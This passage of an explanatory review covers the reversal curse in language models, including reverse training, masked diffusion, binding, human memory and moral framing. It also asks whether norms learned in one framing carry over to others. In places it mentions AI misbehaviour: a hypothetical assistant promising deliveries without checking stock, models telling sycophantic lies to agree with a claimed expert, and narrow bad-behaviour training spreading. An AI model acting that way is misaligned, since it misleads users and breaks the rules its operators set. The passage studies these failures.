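Masked finetuning also raised Llama's score on forward questions about the biographies from 12 to 97 per cent, without any paraphrases. It adds modest overhead because it needs no second model, although each training example contains the passage twice.

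Pan and colleagues' 12.5 per cent for reversed text is hard to reconcile with the 89.7 per cent that Golovneva and colleagues obtained on the same kind of task with a similar model. Scoring can't explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues give credit for partly correct answers, but they may have trained on fewer versions of each fact. The success of reversed text seems to depend more on the details of training than the original results suggest.

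In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) randomly replace words in the model's input but still train it to predict words in their usual order. On questions about invented companies, this method got 27.6 per cent correct. Training on ten paraphrases of every document got 27.4 per cent, and the new method needed only about 15 per cent of the estimated computation. They didn't test reversal, and there is little reason to expect the method to improve it, because when the text names Tom Cruise before his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the model is still never trained to predict his name from hers.

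### Why masked diffusion models reverse better

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which learn from the start by filling in hidden words, are better at reversal. Jeon and colleagues argue that this training does not fully explain why, because the model must still transfer what it learns from one arrangement of words to another. Training on "\_\_ is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches the model to fill a blank to the left of her name, but in the question "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is \_\_", the blank is to the right.

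Jeon and colleagues analysed this in a diffusion model with a single attention layer. Suppose position i is blank and the word B is at position j. B then adds the following amount to the score for answer A:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

Y_{A,B} is how strongly B supports A as an answer, wherever the two words are. The attention weight α_{i,j} is how much the blank draws on position j. Most current language models use position only to compute attention weights, not the content that attention passes on, so moving the blank changes α but not Y. Training with the blank on the left therefore strengthens an entry of Y that the model can also use when the blank is on the right.

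The inner product from the formula for side effects shows the same thing. Let ℒ_left and ℒ_right be the losses for filling the blank on either side of B, and take their gradients with respect to the entries of Y that start from B:

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{left}},\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{right}} \rangle = \alpha_{\mathrm{left}}\,\alpha_{\mathrm{right}}\, \langle p_{\mathrm{left}} - e_A,\; p_{\mathrm{right}} - e_A \rangle > 0$$

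p is the model's list of probabilities for every possible answer, and e_A is the list with a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. In both differences the number for A is negative and all the others are positive, so every product in the sum is positive. With four possible answers, each starting at a probability of 0.25, the last factor is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A training step with the blank on the left therefore also improves the prediction when the blank is on the right. But in a left-to-right model, training on "A then B" doesn't change the entries that start from B.

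How well the blank attends to B from its new position also matters, and this depends on how the model represents position. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on strings with a lower-case letter somewhere before its capital, then tested them on predicting the lower-case letter when the order was swapped. For ten-character strings, reverse accuracy was 43.1 per cent with RoPE, the most common method, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention. It was 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which only adds a number that depends on distance, and 11.5 per cent with an older method that mixes position into the content. A comparable left-to-right model scored zero.

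Large models showed the same pattern. After finetuning on parent-child pairs in one order, LLaDA correctly answered 48.3 or 43.7 per cent of the reverse questions, depending on whether the parent or the child came first in training. Three left-to-right models, including the reasoning-oriented Qwen-3.5 4B, scored between 0.5 and 15.9 per cent. On T-REx, a larger collection of facts, LLaDA scored 81.5 per cent and the left-to-right models scored at most 2.8 per cent. Dream is a diffusion model that its developers built from a left-to-right one, which may be why it scored only 35 per cent on T-REx.

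The analysis reconciles these results with the earlier finding that editing a fact into LLaDA in the forward direction left its reverse answers unchanged. The edit added only a link from the subject to the answer. Random masking sometimes hides the subject, so it also trains a link from the answer to the subject. The model uses the same second link, Y_{A,B}, whether a question's blank is on the left or the right. The first link, Y_{B,A}, remains a separate entry.

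Earlier comparisons, in which models saw each text once, suggested that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to do equally well. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion does better when text is scarce. Diffusion models could repeat the same data up to 100 times and learn almost as much as from new data, compared with about four times for next-token models. The paper attributes this partly to diffusion models seeing words in many different orders.

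### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can use either way, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside models after masked training. They compared masked finetuning with masked language modelling, an older objective in which a model predicts only the missing words, using the text on both sides of each blank. They used Gemma 3 4B for masked finetuning and BERT-Large, a 2018 model that can't write text freely, for masked language modelling. On the simplest benchmark, they trained small models from scratch.

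The training data included most facts in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible. The test used the remaining facts, which had appeared in only one direction. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The table gives the reverse accuracy of the masked methods, in per cent. Its last column is for training that never masked the source, the part of the fact that comes first.

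| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal (single symbols) | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The two methods' scores on nonsense words and celebrities come from very different models, so they don't show which objective is better. The last column is more informative. It shows no correct reversals when a model could use both parts of every fact during training but never had to predict the source from the rest of the fact. In masked finetuning, the model still wrote out the source, but could copy it from the prompt.

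Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran the opposite test and got the same result. They trained a model with masked language modelling but never hid the target, and the model couldn't produce the target even in the forward direction. It had seen the target at every training step and needed it to predict the other words, but this hadn't taught it to produce the target. They point out that post-training often scores only the model's answers, not the user's prompts, so a model may learn to respond to the content of prompts without being able to reproduce it.

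The successful models had learned the direction of the relation as well as the link between the two names. After learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had only linked the names might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", but the successful models never did.

To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the internal state from which a model produces its answer. They compared the states for a forward question and its reverse using cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors. Averaged over 20 facts, the two states were far apart in both kinds of model. With masked language modelling, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. Some distance is unavoidable, because the two states have to lead to different names. But two facts about the same source also lead to different names, and after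 masked finetuning their states were closer together than those of a fact and its reverse.

Even if the states for a fact and its reverse are far apart, the model might apply the same transformation to every fact to get its reverse. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the forward fact. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two sets of vectors, to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. After masked finetuning, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

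This suggests that masked training stores a second entry for the reverse direction. The distances and the probe are the weaker evidence, because they cover few facts and give conflicting results on which kind of model groups facts more by source, and a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated transformation. The zeros in the last column are stronger evidence, because they show that these models gain nothing in reverse from learning a fact forwards.

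### The binding hypothesis

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the reversal curse comes from how models represent people and things, and that a transformer with the right representations could store one fact that works in both directions. In cognitive science, binding is how a brain or an artificial network combines scattered information into one object. A person who reads about the city that hosted the 2024 Olympics, and later about the centre of the French Revolution, connects both to Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that transformers often fail to make such connections.

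To test this, they replaced the name of each entity and relation with its own trainable vector, and the model chose its answer by scoring the vectors of all the concepts. One group of entities appeared in facts stated in both directions, using six pairs of inverse relations. For a second group, the training data contained each fact in only one direction, and the test used the other.

They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks every concept, and the score is 1 divided by the right answer's position. Right answers in first, second and fourth place would score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for a mean of 0.58. Ordinary left-to-right transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.98 on the missing reversals. They had learned the general rule from the first group and applied it to the second. No model trained on names in the experiments described so far had done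 this.

A simplified picture shows how this could happen. Suppose the model goes from a child to the mother by adding a fixed vector r, and has learned from other families that the inverse relation subtracts r. Training on one forward fact adjusts the vectors until

$$e_{\mathrm{child}} + r \approx e_{\mathrm{mother}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad e_{\mathrm{mother}} - r \approx e_{\mathrm{child}}$$

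The reverse fact follows automatically, but only because the same vector represents the mother both when she is the answer and when she is the subject of the question.

When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent in every version of the standard model. They suggest two reasons. The first, inconsistency, is that nothing forces a transformer's two representations of the same person to match. When the person is the subject, the model builds the representation in its lower layers by combining the tokens of the name. When the person is the answer, it forms the representation in its upper layers, before producing the name.

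The other is entanglement. Let a and b be the model's vectors for two people, and let xₐ and x_b be the activity in the layer below that produces them. If both people occur in the same training step, the vector for the first changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert x_a\rVert^2\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(x_a \cdot x_b)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}$$

The second term is a correction meant for the other person. It grows with the overlap between xₐ and x_b, which tends to be larger when the names are similar, so learning about one Mary can disturb what the model has stored about another.

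Wang and Sun then designed a model to deal with both problems. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation instead of the next token. One part of the model turns a name into a vector, and another predicts the answer's vector from the subject's vector and the relation. Training moves the prediction towards the first part's vector for the correct answer's name, and away from the vectors for other concepts in the same batch. The first part therefore represents a person both as subject and as answer.

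This design learned to reverse facts that it had seen in only one direction. It did worse as the model grew deeper or as more entities shared a first or last name. Performance in some deeper models fell almost to zero when each part of a name belonged to 20 entities. Making the layers wider helped only a little, but replacing one layer with a memory layer, in which each name activates its own small set of entries, helped much more. A standard transformer with a memory layer still failed, so the memory layer was useful only when the representations were consistent.

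The ability to reverse facts made other inferences possible. If a model has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can add the first two numbers, but it needs a reversal to store the result as a fact about Z. Wang and Sun built arithmetic problems that needed several such steps and involved up to about 6,500 facts. Their model learned the facts in training and did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two strong models from early 2025 that were given all the facts in their prompts.

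The design is still far from a usable language model. Wang and Sun had to know in advance where in the network the representations would form, and the memory layer relies on each name standing for exactly one thing. It would treat Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who goes by different names in different sources, as several people. The model also picks answers by comparing vectors with a list of known concepts instead of generating text.

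Wang and Sun's diagnosis isn't settled either. In the simple reversal benchmark that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, every entity was also a single symbol, and the training data included 39,800 sequences showing how 20 relations reverse. A model trained with next-token prediction still failed on the 200 facts it had seen in only one direction, so using one symbol per entity isn't always enough. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, mostly with more entities, and scored answers using the concepts' own vectors, but neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

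### Whether adding the reverse solves the problem

Wang and Sun say that reversed data and masked objectives "side-step the fundamental problem", because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. Golovneva and colleagues present reverse training as a way to resolve the curse, and they have a good case when a developer wants a model to answer questions about a set of documents. Masked finetuning brought some reverse scores above 90 per cent, and a user asking about a company's new director needs a correct answer, whether the model stores the fact once or twice.

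Wang and Sun are right, however, that such a model has not learned to store facts in a form that works both ways. If it had, it could learn the next fact in one order and answer in the other. The successful data and masking methods instead train it on each fact in the direction it will need. The Identity Bridge has a similar limit, because someone has to write special sentences for every couple. Reasoning at answer time works around the missing association without adding it. A more direct test would be to take a model pretrained on reversed text, teach it new facts by ordinary finetuning, and ask for them in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues' main comparison doesn't answer this question, because they also used reversed text to finetune their reverse-pretrained model.

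Storing a fact twice also matters when the fact changes. Suppose a company replaces its director and a developer updates the model with a sentence that names the company first. The model may then give the new director's name when asked who runs the company, but still name the company when asked what the old director runs. The editing experiments on LLaDA and Dream suggest this can happen even in models that are good at reversal. To prevent this, the developer would have to find and update both entries, or train the model in a way that ties them together.

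## How people handle reversed associations and reworded moral questions

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues treat this ability as so basic that it seems trivial, but psychologists have debated for decades whether people recall associations equally well in both directions.

### Random word pairs

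Much of the evidence comes from paired-associate learning, in which people study random pairs of words, such as "journey" and "worship", then see one word and try to recall the other. On one view, studying a pair creates two independent links, one in each direction, so one can be strong while the other is weak. On the rival view, it creates a single memory of the pair that either word can bring back.

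Most experiments found that people did about equally well in both directions. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, showed that this doesn't settle the dispute. The argument uses a matrix of associations W, much like the one that explains how a language model can store "B follows A" without "A follows B". If **a** and **b** are the vectors for two words, studying the pair changes the matrix by

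$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma_f\, \mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^{\top} + \gamma_b\, \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$$

The first product retrieves **b** from **a**, and the second retrieves **a** from **b**. The strengths γ_f and γ_b vary from pair to pair. If their averages are equal, people will score equally well in both directions, even if the two strengths are uncorrelated across pairs. The symmetric view makes the stronger prediction that someone who can recall a pair forwards can also recall it backwards.

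To test this, Kahana had 15 students study lists of 12 noun pairs. Each pair appeared for two seconds at a time, once, three times or five times. The students then took two recall tests on every pair, in the same direction both times for half the pairs and in opposite directions for the rest. On the first test they recalled 56.9 per cent of words forwards and 56.5 per cent backwards. Kahana measured how well success on one test predicted success on the other with a statistic called Yule's Q:

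$$Q = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{n_{11}n_{00} + n_{10}n_{01}}$$

Here n₁₁ counts the pairs recalled on both tests, n₀₀ counts those recalled on neither, and the other two terms count those recalled on only one. Q is 0 when results on the two tests are unrelated. If a student recalled 50 pairs both times, 40 neither time and 10 only once (five on each test), Q would be about 0.98. The students' average Q was 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when the direction changed.

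Some pairs are easier than others, which would raise both figures. But if the links were independent, changing the direction should still have lowered Q, and it didn't. Other researchers have since repeated this result several times with word pairs. The result doesn't show that people store only one association, because Kahana accepts that two links would also produce it if they always formed together and with similar strength.

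People had also learned these pairs only minutes earlier, so the pairs aren't quite like facts in a model's weights, or like text in a prompt, which models reverse easily.

### Related words

People's recall looks less symmetric when the paired things are related, as they are in most facts. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, compared unrelated pairs such as "baker" and "mountain" with related ones such as "teacher" and "classroom". They tested each pair repeatedly, switching direction each round and showing the right answer after each attempt. If both directions share one memory, practice in one should help in the next round, but if each direction has its own link, the benefit should appear only when the practiced direction is tested again.

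In their second experiment, with 30 students, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points between the first and second rounds. Accuracy on related pairs rose by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. It then rose by 9 points in the third round, when the direction from the first round returned. This later gain shows that the students still had room to improve in the second round.

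Popov and colleagues suggest that people may store "works in" and "is the workplace of" as separate relations. The students did as well on their first backward test as on their first forward one, so this is not the reversal curse. They had associations in both directions from the start, some probably from before the experiment, but practising one direction didn't strengthen the other. The closest parallel among models comes from editing experiments on masked diffusion models, in which changing a fact in the forward direction left the reverse answers unchanged.

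### Reciting a sequence backwards

People are clearly worse at going backwards through a sequence, such as the alphabet or a poem. They recall word pairs about equally well in either direction, but Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled words from triples and longer lists better in the forward direction. When people recall a list in any order they like, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one after it in the list as with the one before it.

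The right human comparison depends on the test. GPT-4's difficulty naming the preceding sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* resembles people's difficulty recalling sequences backward, though it is more severe. GPT-3's failure to name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is closer to a failure to recall word pairs in reverse, but people recall word pairs about equally well in either direction. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found, in which learning a fact in one order did nothing to help the model recall it in the other.

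### Monkeys, baboons and pigeons

Other animals learn associations well but rarely reverse them. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 31 people and two macaques that had learned to associate pictures with spoken nonsense words. Half the pairs always began with the picture and half with the sound. During the scan, the researchers looked for a stronger response to wrong pairings than to right ones, which would indicate surprise.

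After 24 exposures to each pair, people's brains responded to wrong pairings in both orders, with no detectable difference between the orders. The macaques' brains responded only after about 960 exposures per pair, and only in the order they had learned. A second experiment replaced the sounds with abstract shapes and gave the monkeys rewards that depended on the pictures. Three macaques, one of them from the first experiment, learned the pairs after 24 exposures, but again in only one direction. The macaque finding comes from four monkeys in total, and the journal's reviewers called the macaque evidence "incomplete", partly because the two species' learning and experience are hard to compare.

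*Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons* (Chartier and Fagot, 2023) found a faint sign of reversal in 20 baboons. The animals learned to match shapes in one order and were then tested in the other. They chose correctly 54.1 per cent of the time when the right answers agreed with their training and 45.6 per cent when the right answers contradicted it, where guessing would give 50. They also learned the consistent pairs faster. The effect is weak, but it is more than Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

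Psychologists have studied the same question in research on stimulus equivalence, which is how learners come to treat different things as interchangeable. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 of these studies in people and argued that nearly all might have taught the reverse direction by accident, for example by showing both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) responded in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* with a task in which reversing an association leads to mistakes. For example, when picture O appears, the right choice is pattern P. When P appears, the right choice is a different picture, and on some trials O is the wrong alternative. Anyone who has formed a link from P back to O will be tempted to choose O.

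Twenty people did this task with a one-second gap between the first item and the choices. They were right 58 per cent of the time when the tempting picture was present and 75 per cent when it wasn't, and 18 of the 20 did worse with the picture present. They seem to have formed the reverse association even though the task penalised it. Four pigeons showed no such difference in an earlier version of the task.

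The effect was larger in another group, which was also learning pairs that worked both ways (55 against 81 per cent). Experience with reversible pairs may encourage people to reverse others. In most of the model experiments, training on some facts in both orders did not help models reverse others.

Pigeons can learn to reverse associations under some conditions. Navarro and Wasserman describe experiments in which pigeons were more likely to do so if they had also learned to match each picture to itself. One proposed explanation is that a pigeon treats a picture as two different things, depending on whether it appears first or among the choices, and that the extra training connects the two. This explanation closely resembles the binding hypothesis for transformers, and the training resembles Identity Bridge sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". But the training does not reliably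 work in pigeons when the task offers two choices, so the similarity may be superficial.

### Do people rehearse facts in both directions?

In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, Owain Evans offered a "highly speculative" guess that people, like models, learn in one direction but compensate by rehearsing in both. On this view, people differ from models mainly because they produce some of their own training data, as when a student of Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. People may also remember few of the facts they read in a newspaper, and mostly those they have met in both orders or thought about afterwards.

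Kahana's results fit this conjecture, since repeating a pair in both orders would strengthen both links together. An older experiment that Kahana describes also gives it some support. People read one word pair aloud every second, which left little time for rehearsal, and partway through learning, those tested forwards remembered more than those tested backwards. But deliberate rehearsal can't explain everything, because Van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite a study of infants aged four to five months, who are too young to repeat words to themselves but whose brains still registered wrong pairings in both orders. The essayist gwern raised the possibility that the brain does something similar to rehearsal automatically, by learning to predict in both directions.

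A good way to test Evans's claim would be to teach people invented facts in one order while they repeat an unrelated word aloud, so that they can't rehearse the facts. Separate groups would then answer forward and reverse questions. If Evans is right, blocking rehearsal should reduce reverse recall much more than forward recall.

Readers of the original post proposed an easier version that would ask one group to name celebrities' parents and another to name the parents' children. One reader pointed out that people may recognise a name like Mary Lee Pfeiffer without being able to recall it, which would make naming the child easier than naming the parent. The two names in each pair would need to be equally familiar.

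### Moral questions in different words

People can change their moral verdicts when a question is reworded, even if they don't have to recall anything. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When they were worded in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the equivalent certain option, in which 400 people would die. Many later studies have replicated the effect.

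Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order affected both groups' verdicts by similar amounts, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues.

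Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to people and models. Their first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. Other dilemmas set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. People are known to favour doing nothing in such cases, which is called omission bias, and the models' answers showed this bias more strongly. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as advisers and as research participants.

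The second study, with 490 people, confirmed the bias towards inaction and found another. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever course of action "no" implied. As an illustration, suppose someone asks either "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet?" Let p be the share of answers that favour reporting when the first question is used, and q the share when the second is used. Then

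$$\text{pull towards ``no''} = q - p, \qquad \text{overall support for acting} = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

If a model answers "yes" to the first question 20 per cent of the time and "no" to the second 60 per cent of the time, its support for reporting shifts by 40 points with the wording. Its support averages 40 per cent, which can be compared with people's answers to see whether the model is unusually reluctant to act. A study that only asked "Should I act?" couldn't distinguish a habit of saying "no" from a preference for inaction.

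Cheung and colleagues found no such bias towards answering "no" in people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models' biases appeared across different prompting methods and types of dilemma. Survey researchers have long known that people have a bias in the opposite direction, since respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content.

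Newer models may be less sensitive to order. On legal judgments, GPT-5.2 showed order effects similar to GPT-4o's but weaker, and changing the prompt did not reliably remove them.

People and models are therefore both sensitive to wording and order. Both are biased towards inaction, though to different degrees, but the people who answered the same dilemmas did not share the models' bias towards "no". Neither bias is a reversal curse for values. The reversal curse is a failure to recall something from training when it isn't in the prompt, whereas a model that answers "no" to both questions about the colleague has the whole dilemma in its prompt. These experiments did not teach the models any values or test what they could retrieve from training.

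## What it would mean to learn a value in one direction

Suppose a furniture shop trains an assistant to check the stock before promising a delivery date. Every training example is a chat in which a customer asks when a desk or a sofa will arrive, and in such chats the assistant learns to follow the rule almost perfectly. The shop then connects it to the order system and tells it to clear a backlog of emails. It promises 40 customers delivery on Thursday without once looking at the stock. The results on facts suggest one way this could happen:

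1. Training stores a fact mainly in the direction in which the text presents it, so a question that starts from the other end may not reach it.
2. Developers teach norms with similar updates to the same weights.
3. The training examples for a norm cover only some of the framings in which the model will need it.
4. A norm may therefore hold only in the framings in which the model learned it.

This is a loose inference from experiments on facts. Its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true, because learning a norm in one framing might also change what the model does in others.

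### One fact in many records

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, leogao's conjecture about duplicated storage was the comment closest to this argument. leogao took the word "denormalised" from database design, where engineers sometimes copy a customer's address into every order to avoid looking it up in a second table, but then have to make any correction in every copy.

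One of leogao's examples is close to a value. What looks like a model's feature for human happiness might be three features, one for text with a positive tone, one for descriptions of a happy person, and one for actions that would make a person happy. If so, a developer who trained the model on cheerful stories might strengthen the first two without changing how it chooses actions.

leogao thought it was probably easy to make a model trained by reward behave very incoherently in a small subset of cases, because it holds these separate copies. But leogao expected this to be harder in models with more unified representations, and expected a truly general AI to know that B is A once someone had told it that A is B. Any alignment technique that works only because storage is fragmented might then stop working. Owain Evans agreed that human-like behaviour on many prompts is no reason to assume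 human-like representations.

In the comment, leogao offered a conjecture about facts and features and did not claim that models learn values in one direction. Wang and Sun later tested a similar idea, the binding hypothesis, but only on facts.

### Reversals and changes of framing

A strict reversal swaps what the model receives and what it must produce. The shop's assistant learned to respond to a situation (a customer asking for a date) with an action (checking the stock). An auditor might instead give the assistant the action and ask which situations permit that action. Similarly, a model might learn to turn a written rule into behaviour and then have to infer the rule from examples of the behaviour.

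A change of framing alters the role, wording or format, but the situation still comes before the action. In the emails, for example, the model still receives a customer's request and then has to act on it.

| What the model practised | What it needs to do later | Change | Closest experiments on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going from a situation to an action | Go from an action to the situations that permit it | Strict reversal | Invented people and synthetic biographies |
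| Going from a rule to behaviour | Go from behaviour to the rule | Strict reversal | The same |
| Advising a clerk | Handle the order itself | Framing | Request forms |
| Answering "Should I promise Thursday?" | Answer "Should I hold off?" | Framing | Reworded questions |
| Chatting | Use tools | Framing | Request forms |

The near-zero scores that made the reversal curse well known apply only to the strict reversals. For changes of framing, experiments on facts gave conflicting results. Jang and colleagues' small models failed when the layout changed, but rewording made little difference to the much larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested. Moving from a chat to an order system is a bigger change than either, so neither result settles what would happen to the shop's rule.

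As with Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, the model's answers to the two questions about promising Thursday could also differ because it weighs the contents of the prompts differently, even if it retrieves the same norm both times.

### Most norms have no single inverse

For most norms, the obvious reversal fails the condition that Jeon and colleagues set for a fair test, because it doesn't follow from the original. The shop's rule is that a promise requires a check, and it has one valid turn and one invalid one:

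$$(\text{promise} \Rightarrow \text{checked}) \;\equiv\; (\text{not checked} \Rightarrow \text{no promise})$$

$$(\text{promise} \Rightarrow \text{checked}) \;\not\equiv\; (\text{checked} \Rightarrow \text{promise})$$

The assistant may check the stock for many reasons, such as reordering desks, so a model that followed every check with a promise would have reversed the rule too broadly. The question of which situations permit a stock check has no single right answer, unlike the question of who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

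An assistant sometimes needs the contrapositive, which is the valid way to turn a rule around. If the stock system is down, for example, the assistant can't check, so it must not promise a date. An assistant trained only on chats in which the check worked might never have had to draw that conclusion. The experiments on names and descriptions provide little evidence about whether it would, because they tested a different kind of inference.

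A model also mostly uses a norm in the direction it was learned. Situations come before actions in both training and use, so a customer service assistant can run for years without needing to apply its rule in reverse. The reverse direction matters mainly in review. A model that inspects another agent's logs reads the promise first and has to recall what should have come before it.

Strict reversal is therefore a minor threat to ordinary conduct. It would be more serious if the norm failed when the framing changed, but there a norm has an advantage over a reversed fact.

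### What could carry a norm to a new framing

A reversed question lacks the cue that activated the fact in training, but an email asking for a delivery date has a lot in common with a chat asking for one. A simple model shows how much this could help. Let the model's internal state in framing i be

$$h_i = c + f_i, \qquad \lVert c\rVert^2 = s, \qquad \lVert f_i\rVert^2 = 1-s$$

The vector c represents what the framings share, here that a customer is about to get a date. The vector fᵢ represents what is peculiar to one framing, and all these vectors are orthogonal. Let the score for checking the stock be w·h, with w starting at zero. One training step of equal size in each of n framings makes w proportional to the sum of their states. The score in a new framing, as a share of the score in a practised one, is then

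$$\frac{ns}{ns + 1 - s}$$

If half of the state is shared (s = 0.5), a norm learned in one framing carries over at 50 per cent of its strength, and a norm learned in ten framings carries over at 91 per cent. If only a tenth is shared, the figures are 10 and 53 per cent. If nothing is shared, as with a reversed fact in the four-token table, none of the norm's strength carries over, however many framings the developer adds.

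Varied training helps a norm generalize across situations, provided that the model represents those situations as partly the same and expresses the norm in the same way in each. In a chat, the assistant might write "Let me check", but in an order system it has to issue a command. If the right actions consist of different tokens, training on one may do little for the other, even when the model represents the two situations similarly.

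### Testing for shared features

Whether models have shared features of this kind is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it most closely for truth, leogao's other example. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared almost exactly the two cases leogao distinguished, false claims and wrong answers. They trained probes on a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to questions paired with right or wrong answers.

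In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes carried over to exam questions and trivia, and they generally did better on the exam questions than probes trained on those questions. When Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers, the share of correct answers rose from 55.3 to 64.1 per cent. This counts against separate storage in the case leogao picked.

More capable models also seemed to have more unified representations, as leogao had expected. In Llama-2-7B, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they succeeded on all six, although success only required beating chance.

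Other tests found features that did not carry over. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including statements about ethical and unethical behaviour. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true item above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

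A probe trained on every kind of truth and lying together worked on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specific features, so a probe's failure to carry over from one kind to another doesn't show that a model lacks a shared feature.

They then tested which features affect the model's behaviour by adding them to the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions. Most of the specific features made the model favour right answers slightly more, and the general one slightly less. These small effects come from a test of factual knowledge, which suits features learned from facts. Even so, a feature that a probe can detect may have little influence on behaviour. A norm will generalise only if training ties the action to a shared feature that the model uses.

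Post-training may also make a model represent truthfulness less similarly across situations. In the 70-billion-weight model, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 in the chat version. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to teach honesty in general, because the temptation to flatter an expert is one of the situations where honesty matters most in a chat model.

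Wording, format and earlier conversation affect these features too:

- Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that an instruction to judge correctness changed the direction that separates true from false. Probes trained on simple facts also did worse when judging a statement took several steps.
- *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes carried over from statements to short conversations ending in a lie, but had more trouble with other formats. A fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies helped considerably.
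- In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a conversation about chakras lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about chakras from 77.8 per cent to zero. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

leogao's picture is therefore partly right. Models have shared features as well as separate ones, and the fourth step of the argument depends on which of them a given norm becomes attached to. Some dispositions clearly attach to something broad. In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans describes how training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

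### Absent, unreached or outweighed

When the shop's assistant promises a date without checking, it may never have learned the rule. It may instead have learned the rule in a form that the email task doesn't trigger. Or the task may trigger the rule, but the assistant follows something else instead, such as an instruction to clear the backlog by noon. These faults need different fixes, and we can't distinguish them by counting broken promises.

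Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models without assuming that models know things as people do. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and describe three ways in which a competent model can still fail:

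- **An extra demand in the task.** Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when asked which sentence is better English. The question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can reason first.
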